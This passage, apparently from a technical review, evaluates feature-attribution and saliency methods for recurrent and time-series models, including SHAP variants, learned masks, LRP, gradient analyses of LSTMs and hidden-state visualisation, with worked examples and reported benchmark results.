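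Ismail and colleagues used ten layouts, which made 70 datasets in all. In some, the signal filled a block in the middle of the sequence, and in others the block moved from sample to sample. Some signals took up only a few time steps or features, under 5% of the cells. In the "positional" layouts, the class depended on where the signal was and not on its value. The team also used images of handwritten digits, treating one axis as time.

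They trained an LSTM, an LSTM variant that can look back at inputs from several steps, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters along the sequence and has no hidden state. They reported results for networks with over 95% accuracy. The ten methods they applied included plain gradients, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP, sampled Shapley values and three methods that replace or shuffle inputs, but not LIME.

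Precision measured how much of the credit in high-scoring cells fell on cells with signal, and recall measured how much of the signal received high scores. Both depended more on the network than on the method, and no method was clearly best. For the LSTM, deleting the top-scored cells lowered accuracy about as fast as deleting cells at random. This fits an earlier finding by the same group that an LSTM's gradients vanish for early inputs.

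The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly all the features at those steps, whether or not they carried signal. Across features, recall was therefore very high and precision very low. A doctor reading such a map would learn that something mattered at 3 a.m., but not whether it was the blood pressure or the oxygen level.

Ismail and colleagues concluded that the methods confuse importance in time with importance among features. When they gave the same data to an ordinary image network as an image, the maps highlighted the right cells. The maps were also clear when they rearranged the data into one long series with a single feature. They left the mathematical cause open. In a recurrent model, this may be partly because all features at step $t$ reach later outputs through the same $h_t$, so a strong path from that state raises all their gradients together.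 That can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network had the same problem.

One remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time and features separately. Let $R_{i,s}(X)$ be the score that an existing method gives feature $i$ at step $s$.

1. Set all features at step $t$ to zero, which gives the sequence $X^{(-t)}$, and compute how much the whole map changes: $\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s} |R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(X^{(-t)})|$.
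2. If $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, set each feature at step $t$ to zero in turn and compute the change in the map in the same way.
3. Multiply the two changes to get the final score for that feature at that step.

The improvement was moderate. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, rescaling raised the score of plain gradients on the convolutional network from 0.33 to 0.40 when the signal stayed in the middle and from 0.23 to 0.34 when it moved. It didn't help SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP in the published maps. A sequence of 50 steps and 50 features can need up to 2,550 maps, though another version of the method needs about 100. Rescaling also works by setting inputs to zero, which is an ordinary value for random noise centred on zero but would be a strange one for a heart rate.

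A network can classify a sequence correctly without using every cell that carries signal. One weakness of the benchmark is that an explanation loses recall for leaving out the unused cells, even though it is accurate. Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, avoided this by explaining artificial models whose relevant features and time windows they had set themselves. Five of the ten features were relevant, and they scored importance over a whole population of cases.

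| Method | Relevant features found | Reported features that were irrelevant | Separate windows reported (true number: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, combined over cases | 71% | 29% | 8.5 |
| SAGE, a global relative of SHAP | 81% | 19% | 11.1 |
| Shuffling single time steps | 84% | 16% | 9.3 |
| TIME, which swaps whole windows | 93% | 4% | 4.9 |

TIME is Sood and Craven's own method. It reports at most one window per feature, and each relevant feature in the test had exactly one, so the last column overstates how well it performs. TIME was also better at finding the relevant features, which is more convincing evidence for removing neighbouring steps together.

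### Deleting the top-scored inputs

With real data, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so researchers usually test an explanation by deleting the inputs with the highest scores. If the output changes a lot, they count the explanation as accurate. But this test feeds the model the same kind of altered sequence that SHAP and LIME do, so the explanation and the test can both be wrong in the same way. In the heart-monitor example, setting the middle reading to zero gave it an enormous score. Deleting it the same way moves the output from 1 to 74, so the explanation passes the test.

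Ismail and colleagues found evidence of this kind of failure. In most cases, the methods whose deletions lowered accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall. To keep their own altered sequences realistic, they replaced deleted cells with new draws from the process that generated the background, which they could do only because they had made the data themselves.

Another option is to retrain the model after the deletion, so that it learns from sequences with missing parts. But this tests a new model, which can learn to use inputs that the old one ignored. Sood and Craven retrained an LSTM that predicts death in intensive care, keeping only the 31 features and time windows that TIME had selected. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.835, against 0.838 for the original. With 31 features and windows chosen at random, it still scored 0.801. Much of the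 information was available in many places, so the retrained model's score is weak evidence of which places the original model relied on.

Deleting many inputs at once can also mislead because positive and negative contributions can cancel out, a problem Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) describe in *TIMING*. Suppose a model adds up four contributions of +5, −5, +1 and +1. An explanation that correctly ranks the first two highest fails the test, because deleting both leaves the output unchanged. An explanation that wrongly ranks the two small contributions highest passes, because deleting them changes the output by 2.

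Jang and colleagues showed how much the ranking method matters for a GRU that predicts death in hospital. They ran two tests with the same integrated gradients scores, deleting 10% of the inputs each time. When they deleted the inputs with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same. When they deleted those with the largest positive scores, only 85.5% did, a better result than three recent methods designed for time series achieved.

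They instead delete inputs one at a time and add up the absolute changes in the output. In the example, the correct ranking then gets 10 and the wrong one gets 2. This fixes the cancellation, but the sequences are still artificial. On the hospital data, the total for integrated gradients fell from 0.549 to 0.243 when Jang and colleagues replaced deleted values with averages instead of zeros. More than half of the measured effect therefore depended on the choice of replacement.

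### The intensive-care study

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, examined a network that predicted every five minutes whether a patient would develop circulatory failure in the next 12 hours. Each patient's record had 231 features, including vital signs, drugs and laboratory results, over 2,016 steps (seven days), for a total of 465,696 cells. A full set of explanations for one patient, with one map for each prediction, would contain about 939 million scores per class.

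They applied 14 methods, including integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, a SHAP version of DeepLIFT, several ways of replacing or shuffling inputs, and two kinds of learned mask. For most of these, they compared the maps for two consecutive steps while a patient was in circulatory failure. The maps differed sharply, although only five minutes had passed. The gradient and SHAP maps also put nearly all the credit on the current step, so they did not show how the danger had built up.

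These results are a warning to anyone planning to show such maps at a bedside, but they are weaker evidence that the maps were wrong. Yadav and Subbian expected an accurate explanation to change slowly because a patient's condition does. But the latch's scores changed between two steps even though its output and memory stayed the same, so a sharp change can be correct. A map that gives earlier readings almost no importance can also be correct, if the network mostly uses the latest ones. Yadav and Subbian did not run tests that could show whether the maps were wrong or accurately reflected the network.

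Some of the maps do point to an error. Several methods that replace or shuffle inputs gave nonzero scores to steps after the prediction. The network was causal, meaning that later inputs could not affect earlier predictions, so those scores should have been exactly zero. The likely cause is a fault in how the software altered the inputs or matched them to outputs.

The study covered only two patients. Its network was a transformer, so the study can't show what happens when an input reaches the output through a hidden state. The steps chosen for comparison also fell during circulatory failure, although the network's task was to predict failure in patients who did not yet have it. The maps may therefore describe how the network behaves in situations it wasn't trained for.

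### Learned masks

Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks. Instead of trying many random combinations of inputs, a computer searches for one mask that keeps the output nearly the same while hiding as much of the sequence as possible. Write $m_{t,i}$ for the mask's value for feature $i$ at step $t$, where 1 keeps the input and 0 replaces it with $b_{t,i}$. In outline, the search minimises

$$\bigl|f(X) - f(m \odot X + (1-m) \odot b)\bigr| + \lambda_1 \sum_{t,i} m_{t,i} + \lambda_2 \sum_{t,i} |m_{t,i} - m_{t-1,i}|.$$

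The second term keeps the mask small and the third keeps it smooth over time. The final mask values are the scores.

Dynamask (2021) replaces hidden values with a blurred or moving average of their neighbours. This avoids sudden jumps, but a local average can't reflect a pattern that spans days. ExtremalMask (2023) learns the replacement values together with the mask, so they can depend on the whole sequence. In the intensive-care study, both produced smoother maps than the other methods, and their scores rose before the onset of failure.

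This comparison favoured the masks in two ways. Masks of this kind are built partly to be smooth, so their smoothness is weak evidence that they describe the network correctly. Each mask also explained the predictions for the whole week at once, so it would naturally give credit to more of the week than a gradient map, which explained the prediction at a single step.

A small mask can also hide inputs that mattered. If masked inputs are replaced with 0, keeping either alarm in the latch sequence $(1, 0, 1)$ preserves the output. A search for the smallest mask therefore arbitrarily keeps one alarm and hides the other.

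Jang and colleagues compared the masks with older methods on their hospital GRU. When they deleted the top 20% of inputs at once, ExtremalMask looked much better than integrated gradients, because its deletions changed 6.8% of predictions against 2.6%. When they deleted inputs one at a time, integrated gradients looked better.

| Method | Total change in output over 50 single deletions |
|---|---|
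| TIMING | 0.366 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.327 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.204 |
| LIME | 0.071 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 |

Jang and colleagues argue that this happens because the masks tend to give zero importance to inputs that push against the prediction. If a model predicts that a patient will die, such a mask might leave out the signs of recovery.

The ranking doesn't hold on every dataset. On artificial data whose signal depended on a hidden condition, LIME had a precision of 0.94 and ExtremalMask 0.56, and ExtremalMask's recall was 0.01. On another artificial dataset, ExtremalMask had the highest precision, at 0.98. An analyst choosing a method by its benchmark results should therefore check how closely the benchmark's data resemble their own.

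### Realistic replacements and meaningful segments

The heart monitor example gives a sensible result if the removed reading is replaced with a value on the straight line between its neighbours. In the record 72, 73, 74, the replacement is 73, so the output stays at 1 and the middle reading scores 0. In the record 72, 110, 74, the replacement is again 73, and the output falls from 38 to 1, so the spike scores 37.

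Replacing part of a record with a straight line can hide a steady trend. If blood pressure falls from 120 to 80 in equal steps, a line drawn across the middle of the record reproduces the fall exactly, so that part scores 0 even if the model's output depended on the fall. Any replacement that predicts the missing values well has the same problem, because a perfect prediction leaves the record unchanged.

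Other methods keep or replace whole segments of a sequence. TIMING leaves random segments of the real sequence in place while it computes integrated gradients, so the altered sequences stay closer to real ones. This improved results slightly on the hospital data, as the table shows. TIME replaces a window with the same window from another patient. The values inside the window are realistic, but they may not fit the readings around them, and Sood and Craven acknowledge that this can inflate the scores of correlated features.

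ShapeX, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SHAPEX*, combines straight-line replacement with segments that follow the shape of the data. It first learns a small set of short patterns, called shapelets, that match parts of the training series, differ from one another and help predict the class. In a new series, it marks the segments that resemble each shapelet, treats each segment as one input and computes its Shapley value. To run faster, it uses only coalitions of segments that are connected in time.

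Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on several networks, including an LSTM. On four artificial datasets with planted patterns, it scored between 0.60 and 0.82 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Integrated gradients came second on all four, scoring between 0.25 and 0.51, and Dynamask's recall was below 0.04 on each. On heart recordings in which experts had marked the important waves, ShapeX scored 0.72 and the runner-up 0.65. The tests used only single-variable series, so they don't show whether ShapeX would resolve the confusion between time and features.

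Most of the gain came from ShapeX's learned patterns. In tests with a transformer on the heart recordings, using zeros instead of straight lines lowered the combined score only from 0.72 to 0.71, though precision fell from 0.84 to 0.77. Leaving out the training term that makes the patterns match the data lowered the combined score to 0.24. In another test, equal-length segments did worse than the learned ones. This conflicts with the broader comparison of segmentation methods for SHAP, where equal-length segments usually performed best, but that comparison did not include ShapeX's patterns.

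Huang and colleagues present ShapeX's scores as causal, and in one sense they are, because replacing a segment changes the model's input directly. But they tested the scores against planted patterns and expert markings, which need not be what a network used. On the heart recordings, ShapeX scored 0.72 for the transformer, the LSTM and a convolutional network alike, while integrated gradients scored between 0.42 and 0.50. Huang and colleagues regard this stability as a strength, but it could also mean that the patterns ShapeX learns from the class labels determine most of the explanation, whichever network is being explained. One could test this by training a network to rely on some other part of the recording, such as an artificial mark at the start, and checking whether ShapeX finds it.

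## Following gradients and relevance back through time

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays the same. It needs no baseline and no spliced sequences, so it avoids the impossible inputs that SHAP and LIME can create. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every feature at every step. A saliency is an importance score taken from a gradient.

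### One factor per step

An early input $x_t$ changes the hidden state $h_t$, which changes $h_{t+1}$, and so on up to $h_T$, which the readout turns into the output $y_T$. The chain rule multiplies the sensitivities of these links:

$$\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y_T}{\partial h_T}\;\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

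The first factor comes from the readout, and the last comes from the step where the input enters the memory. There is one factor in between for each step across which the memory carries the information.

A memory that holds one number and has a fixed forget gate $f$ updates as $c_t = f c_{t-1} + x_t$. If the output is $c_T$, its gradient with respect to $x_t$ is $f^{\,T-t}$, because each step back multiplies the gradient by $f$. With a forget gate of 0.9, an input from 50 steps back has a gradient of $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, about 0.5% of the newest input's. With a gate of 0.99, the gradient is about 61% of the newest input's.

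In an LSTM, the forget gate multiplies the gradient at every step along the direct route through the cell state. Other routes pass through $h_{t-1}$, which feeds the gates and the candidate content, and these routes also multiply the gradient by a weight matrix at every step. Ismail and colleagues argue that if those matrices are small enough, the other routes become negligible and each step contributes roughly $o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$.

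That formula underestimates how much of the gradient survives. It applies the output gate $o_t$ at every step, but a value that stays in the cell passes through an output gate only once, when the model reads it. If the forget gates are 0.9, the output gates are 0.5 and the cell values are small, the formula leaves less than $10^{-17}$ of the gradient after 50 steps, while the route through the cell leaves about 0.3%. Their main point, that the forget gates largely determine how far back a gradient reaches, still holds.

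### Vanishing saliency

Ismail and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 on artificial sequences with 100 steps and 100 features. They filled each sequence with random noise, then added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They also tried an LSTM with max pooling, which passes the readout the largest value that each hidden-state entry reaches across all the steps.

| Position of the signal | Accuracy, plain LSTM | Overlap of saliency and sequence | Accuracy, max pooling | Overlap, max pooling |
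|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 99.9% | 0.002 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.001 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.002 |

The first row is weak evidence that saliency vanishes. With two classes, 53.4% accuracy is close to guessing, so the plain LSTM had learned almost nothing about the early signal, and even an accurate saliency map would show little there. The middle row is better evidence because the saliency didn't overlap with the signal even though the network was right 98.6% of the time. Everything after step 70 was noise, so to reach that accuracy the network must have carried information about the signal for at least 30 steps.

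A network can use a signal whose gradients are very small by adding up many small contributions. Suppose the LSTM only kept a running total of all its inputs, with a forget gate of 0.9, and the signal covered all 100 features. Its accuracy would be 51% for the early signal, 97% for the middle one and 100% for the late one, close to the real figures. Each cell in the middle block would have at most 4% of the gradient of a cell at the last step, and the whole block would have about 4% of the total. The block would still usually determine the answer, because the noise in the other cells mostly cancels out. Every gradient in this example is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from a cell's small gradient that the network doesn't use it.

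The overlap score compares the saliency in each cell with the absolute value of the input there, noise included, so even a map that ignored the noise perfectly would score well below 1. The max-pooling results also suggest that decay over time can't be the only reason for the low scores. Pooling gives the gradient a short route from the output to the early steps, and the network classified the early signal almost perfectly, yet the overlap was only 0.002.

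Brain scans provided a more realistic test. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM to identify a person's task from a recording of the task and the rest period after it. Networks trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, so it held no useful information. But more than 70% of the cells in the top tenth of the LSTM's saliency map came from the rest period. Deleting that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while deleting the cells highlighted by a different network's map lowered it by 6%, so the LSTM relied on cells that its own map had missed.

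The different network used the proposed remedy, input-cell attention. At each step, it feeds the LSTM a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, which gives the gradient a direct route to each input. On the artificial data, the overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 for all three positions. However, this network has to keep every past input available, so its map doesn't show what a fixed-size memory would have retained.

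### Zero gradients on the latch

Gradients can also disappear when the model has forgotten nothing. On the alarm latch, $h_t = h_{t-1} + (1-h_{t-1})x_t$, writing an input at step $t$ contributes a factor of $1-h_{t-1}$ to its gradient, and carrying the memory through step $t$ contributes a factor of $1-x_t$. For the sequence $(1, 0, 1)$, the first alarm's gradient is $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$, because the third input is a full alarm and makes the last factor 0. The second and third inputs have gradients of 0 because the memory was already full.

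All three zeros are correct. If the first alarm were 0.99 instead of 1, the third would fill the remaining 0.01 and the panel would still be fully lit. The output is saturated, meaning that no small change to any input changes it.

Integrated gradients gets around saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

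Along the line, the alarms are below full strength, so neither fills the memory alone and both have nonzero gradients. The scores are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, as in the GradientSHAP calculation with a baseline of 0. They add up to the change in output, as integrated gradients always do, but they come from half-strength alarms that a real panel would never receive.

Integrated gradients doesn't help with the running total, because that model is linear and its gradient is the same everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. Each score is just the plain gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, so the scores of early inputs still fade.

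Like SHAP, both methods also fail to distinguish models that compute the same function but store different information, because gradients with respect to the inputs depend only on the function from inputs to output. The three-slot register from the discussion of SHAP stores every alarm, while the latch stores only whether there was one. If the register computes its output as $1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)$ from its slots $s_1$ to $s_3$, its gradients after three steps match the latch's on every input.

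### Relevance and the gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the values inside the network. It starts with the output's value, called its relevance, and passes this back layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. For a sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Squashing functions pass relevance back unchanged. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the constant $b_j$ and $\epsilon$ absorb.

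A gate multiplies a signal, so the rule for sums doesn't apply. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) describes this as treating gates as weights that change from step to step. The 2018 paper adopted the rule because earlier work suggested that LRP performs badly on LSTMs when gates also receive relevance.

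Suppose a cell holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9 and the model adds 0.18. The new value is $0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90$, so 80% of the cell's relevance goes back to the old contents and 20% to the new input. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) explains that the old cell state also receives relevance through the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which fed the current step.

If a step writes nothing to the cell, LRP passes all the cell's relevance back to its old contents, whatever the forget gate's value. After 50 such steps with a gate of 0.9, the early input's gradient has shrunk to 0.5% of its original value, but the input still receives all the relevance. LRP measures the share of the current contents that came from an input, regardless of how much those contents have faded.

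These shares can become unstable when contributions cancel. If the old contents supply 0.72 and the new input supplies −0.71, the cell holds 0.01. Without $\epsilon$, the two shares are 72 and −71 times the cell's relevance.

LRP can also give different answers for two ways of writing the same calculation. In the latch's original form, the third write is $(1-h_2)x_3 = 0$, so all the relevance goes back through the memory and the scores for $(1, 0, 1)$ are 1, 0 and 0, which are the amounts each step wrote. But the same update can be written as $h_t = (1-x_t)h_{t-1} + x_t$, with $1-x_t$ as the gate. At step 3, the old contents then contribute 0 and the new alarm contributes 1, so the scores become 0, 0 and 1.

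An LSTM's equations are fixed, so an analyst explaining one doesn't face this choice. However, the example shows that relevance depends on how a network computes its output, which is useful for tracing memory but makes the scores harder to interpret. The gate rule can also miss an input that matters. If a password change only opens the input gate for the next transfer, the rule assigns all the relevance to the transfer and none to the password change.

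### Contextual decomposition and two tests

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu published in 2018, runs forward through the sequence rather than backward. The analyst chooses a word or phrase, and the method splits the LSTM's state at every step into a part $\beta_t$ from that phrase and a part $\gamma_t$ from everything else. If the readout for a class has weights $w$, the phrase scores $w^\top \beta_T$. This comes close to isolating the phrase's memory trace, but the LSTM's nonlinear functions mix the two parts, so the method has to approximate them with linear ones. Some such rule is necessary because inputs can interact in memory. The latch's memory after $(x_1, 0, x_3)$, for example, is $x_1 + x_3 - x_1x_3$, and the last term depends on both inputs.

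In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested these methods on a problem with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to add two marked numbers in a sequence, and another 50 to subtract the second marked number from the first.

Four methods recovered the two numbers almost perfectly on addition: gradient times input, contextual decomposition, the version of LRP that assigns no relevance to gates, and occlusion, which replaces one input at a time with zero. Subtraction is harder because the network has to store which number came first. A perfect explanation of subtraction would have a correlation of 1 with the first number and −1 with the second.

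| Method, on subtraction | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two marked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |
| LRP, gate gets half | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% |
| LRP, split in proportion to gate and signal | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% |

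Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks had always seen two marked numbers in training and became unreliable when one was missing. SHAP and LIME also remove inputs, so they may fail for the same reason. Contextual decomposition probably did poorly because gates were stuck near 0 or 1, where linear approximations are poor. The LRP results are good evidence that assigning no relevance to gates works better than the alternative rules, but the test sequences had at most 14 steps, so the results provide little evidence about long memories.

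Their second test used an LSTM that rated film reviews. They deleted up to three words per sentence, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the loss of accuracy on a scale where 0 is random deletion and 100 is deletion guided by occlusion. LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient times input 66 and the squared gradient 35. Contextual decomposition did well here after failing at subtraction, perhaps because sentiment often depends on a few strong words, whatever their order. The deletion test also favours methods that resemble occlusion.

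The signs of the relevance scores carry information that a squared gradient loses. When the LSTM rated phrases such as "not good" as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 to that rating, and the positive word had an average of −1.4.

### Influence paths

Gradients, LRP and contextual decomposition score inputs. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, scored the routes that an input's effect takes through the gates and cells. If a network is a graph of connected nodes, the chain rule makes the gradient of output $y$ with respect to input $x$ a sum over every path between them:

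$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths}}\; \frac{\partial v_1}{\partial v_0}\,\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial v_1}\cdots\frac{\partial v_m}{\partial v_{m-1}}.$$

Each path runs through nodes $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_m$, with $v_0 = x$ and $v_m = y$, and its score is the product of the partial derivatives between successive nodes. Lu and colleagues averaged this product over points on a straight line from a baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does, so saturation is less of a problem.

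They studied a two-layer LSTM language model on sentences in which a noun separates the subject from its verb, as in "boys behind the tree run". They explained the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To isolate grammatical number, they moved the subject's vector from the midpoint between its singular and plural forms to its real value and kept the rest of the sentence unchanged.

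One path carried the most positive influence in every type of sentence. It enters the first layer's cell through the candidate content, moves up to the second layer, and stays in that layer's cell until the verb. The derivative along the cell-to-cell part of this path is a product of forget gates, so this is the route the LSTM was designed to provide.

The path's share of the positive influence fell from 47% for a singular subject directly before its verb to between 3% and 7% in the longest sentences. Lu and colleagues point out that 3% is large when there are more than 40,000 paths. It is about 1,200 times an equal share, but most of the influence still took other paths. They expected the share to keep falling in longer contexts, and the number of paths grows exponentially, so the method would be hard to apply to a customer history of 139 events.

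In the second layer's cell, two of the 650 entries consistently had the most influence. They were the same two that Lakretz and colleagues had found by switching off single units.

Lu and colleagues checked the path scores by fixing parts of the network at their average values and measuring how often the network still preferred the correct verb (guessing would give 50%).

| What could still vary | Sentences with one phrase between subject and verb | Sentences with a phrase and an adverb |
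|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87% | 96% |
| Everything except the subject's candidate content | 51% | 55% |
| Only the subject's candidate content | 70% | 69% |
| Everything except the intervening noun's candidate content | 93% | 99% |

The second row shows that the network needed the subject's candidate content. It doesn't prove that the main path was responsible, because fixing that content blocks the main path and thousands of others. The third row also weakens Lu and colleagues' claim that the main path is sufficient to maintain performance, since the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing when only this content could vary.

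The last row shows that the intervening noun's number travels along a similar path, and that blocking this path made the model more accurate. The model can therefore store the subject's number correctly and still make an error because the intervening noun outweighs the subject, which a score on the subject alone would not reveal.

### POPGym Arcade

Gradients can also reach far back in time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built ten video games for *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, each in two versions with the same rules, screen size and controls. One version shows the player everything relevant, and the other hides part of it. In Battleship, for example, the full version shows every earlier hit and miss, while the partial version shows only the result under the cursor.

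The pairs allow two comparisons. The observability gap is an agent's score on the full version minus its score on the partial one. It measures how well the agent's memory makes up for information hidden from the screen. The memory bias compares agents with and without memory on the full version, where memory should be unnecessary. Agents built on Gated DeltaNet and on MinGRU, a simplified GRU, had nearly equal average scores on the partial games, 0.469 and 0.471. But Gated DeltaNet's gap was smaller by 0.090 and its bias worse by 0.091. The final scores alone would not show that Gated DeltaNet was better at recovering the hidden information but worse at learning to play.

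To see which earlier screens affected a decision, Wang and colleagues computed gradients back through the memory to single pixels. Their agents estimate a value $Q(\hat s_n, a)$, the future reward expected from action $a$, where $\hat s_n$ is what the memory passes on at step $n$. The saliency of an earlier screen $o_t$ is

$$\sum_{a}\left\lVert \frac{\partial Q(\hat s_n, a)}{\partial \hat s_n}\,\frac{\partial \hat s_n}{\partial o_t}\right\rVert_2^2.$$

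A single map could be an unlucky example, so they also defined the recall density, which is each screen's share of the total gradient:

$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat s_n, a)\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(\hat s_n, a)\rVert_1}.$$

They rescaled every game to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the shares over many games.

In the full versions, the current screen contains everything needed to value an action, so a perfect estimate wouldn't need the past. But with all seven kinds of memory and in all ten games, a substantial share of the density fell on the first two-thirds of the game. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. It appeared even though the agents had a connection that let the current screen bypass the memory. It also appeared with two other training methods and in an experiment where the agent had to predict only the immediate reward.

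The density alone doesn't prove that the agents had learned something wrong. Earlier screens help predict the current one, so a network can combine them and still value actions correctly in familiar games. The shares also always add up to 1, so they can't show how large the total effect was. The project page, *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, describes the agents as memorising noise, but the gradients alone don't establish that.

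The stronger evidence comes from altering what the agent saw earlier. Wang and colleagues recorded games, added noise to one screen in each recording, and ran the agent's network on the altered recording. With a linear recurrent memory called the LRU, the noise could change the preferred action 50 and even 100 steps later in a pole-balancing game. The noise might have confused the part of the network that processes images, so in another test they only shuffled the first few screens. Each screen was then familiar, but later decisions still changed. They call this effect recurrent state contamination.

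These tests show what can happen, but the published examples don't establish how often. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether smearing is why agents with memory score worse.

### Sensitivity and use

The product of step factors can account for both vanishing saliency and value smearing, even though they look like opposite findings. Suppose a memory has the same forget factor at every step and a game lasts 100 steps. A factor of 0.9 puts about 3% of the recall density in the first two-thirds of the game, while a factor of 0.99 puts 54% there. How far back a gradient reaches therefore depends on the factors a particular network learned, not on recurrence alone.

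The saliency map for the LSTM with the middle signal missed inputs that the model used, so it was a poor guide to the evidence. In the games, the maps highlighted old screens, and adding noise to an old screen did change later decisions, so the maps were broadly right. The problem there was the agents' dependence on the past.

A large gradient doesn't show that the model stored anything either. On the quiet sequence $(0, 0, 0)$, every input to the latch has a gradient of 1, because an alarm at any step would light the panel, even though the memory stays empty throughout. On $(1, 0, 1)$, the memory holds an alarm, but every gradient is 0. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change, not what the memory contains or what produced the output.

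One can also measure memory use from behaviour alone. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) estimates how much information an earlier step adds about an agent's action, given everything that happened since. Suppose each of the latch's three inputs is an alarm half the time and someone reads the panel only at the end. The first input then adds a quarter of a bit of information about the output, because it matters only when the other two are quiet. This measure detects the dependence that the gradients at $(1, 0, 1)$ miss.

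However, the method averages over many runs, so it can't explain a single decision. Dann and colleagues proved that the total over all earlier steps is a lower bound on the memory that any agent with the same behaviour must have. They applied the method to agents for 49 Atari games and found that the agents used earlier screens much more in some games than in others. Those agents received the last four screens together, so the study didn't test a recurrent memory.

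For a single decision, gradients are most useful for choosing what to test. One backward calculation gives a gradient for each of the 139 events in a customer's history, and the bank can then replace the few events with the largest gradients and rerun the model. It should also test some events whose gradients are small, particularly when the fraud score is close to 0 or 1, because saturation can make the gradient small even for the event that caused the score.

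## What pictures of the hidden state show

Researchers can see what a model's memory contains by recording the hidden state at every step and plotting it. Scores for inputs, including gradients, don't show this. A network with 128 units, as the entries of the hidden state are called, produces 64,000 numbers over 500 steps, so a readable picture has to compress them or leave most of them out.

### Heat maps and coloured text

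A heat map of the hidden state has a row for each unit and a column for each time step, and the colour of each cell shows the unit's value at that step. If a row changes colour at an event in the input and then keeps the new colour, it may be a memory trace of that event.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They coloured each character by the value of $\tanh(c)$ in one memory cell at a time, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell was on only inside quotation marks. Another cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended. Other cells responded to comments in the code or to the depth of indentation.

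The quotation cell kept track of a quotation about 230 characters long. During training, the error signal travelled back only 100 characters, so the network never learned directly from a dependency of that length. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. They also found cells suited to long-term storage, whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time.

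The best networks had hundreds of cells each, and the pictures show only a few that people could interpret. The pictures also don't prove that the network used the quotation cell to predict the closing quotation mark. The LSTM did predict characters that depend on distant text better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters, so something in the network must have carried that information, but not necessarily the cell in the picture.

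### Matching patterns in LSTMVis

In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) object that heat maps draw attention to neighbouring rows, although the order of the units is arbitrary. Their tool draws each unit as a line running along the text. The analyst selects a phrase and a threshold $\ell$, and the tool finds the set $S_1$ of units whose values stay at or above $\ell$ throughout the phrase. The analyst can also require that these values be below $\ell$ just before or just after the phrase.

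The tool then searches a large body of text for passages that turn on similar units. For a passage from step $a$ to step $b$, it computes

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\},$$

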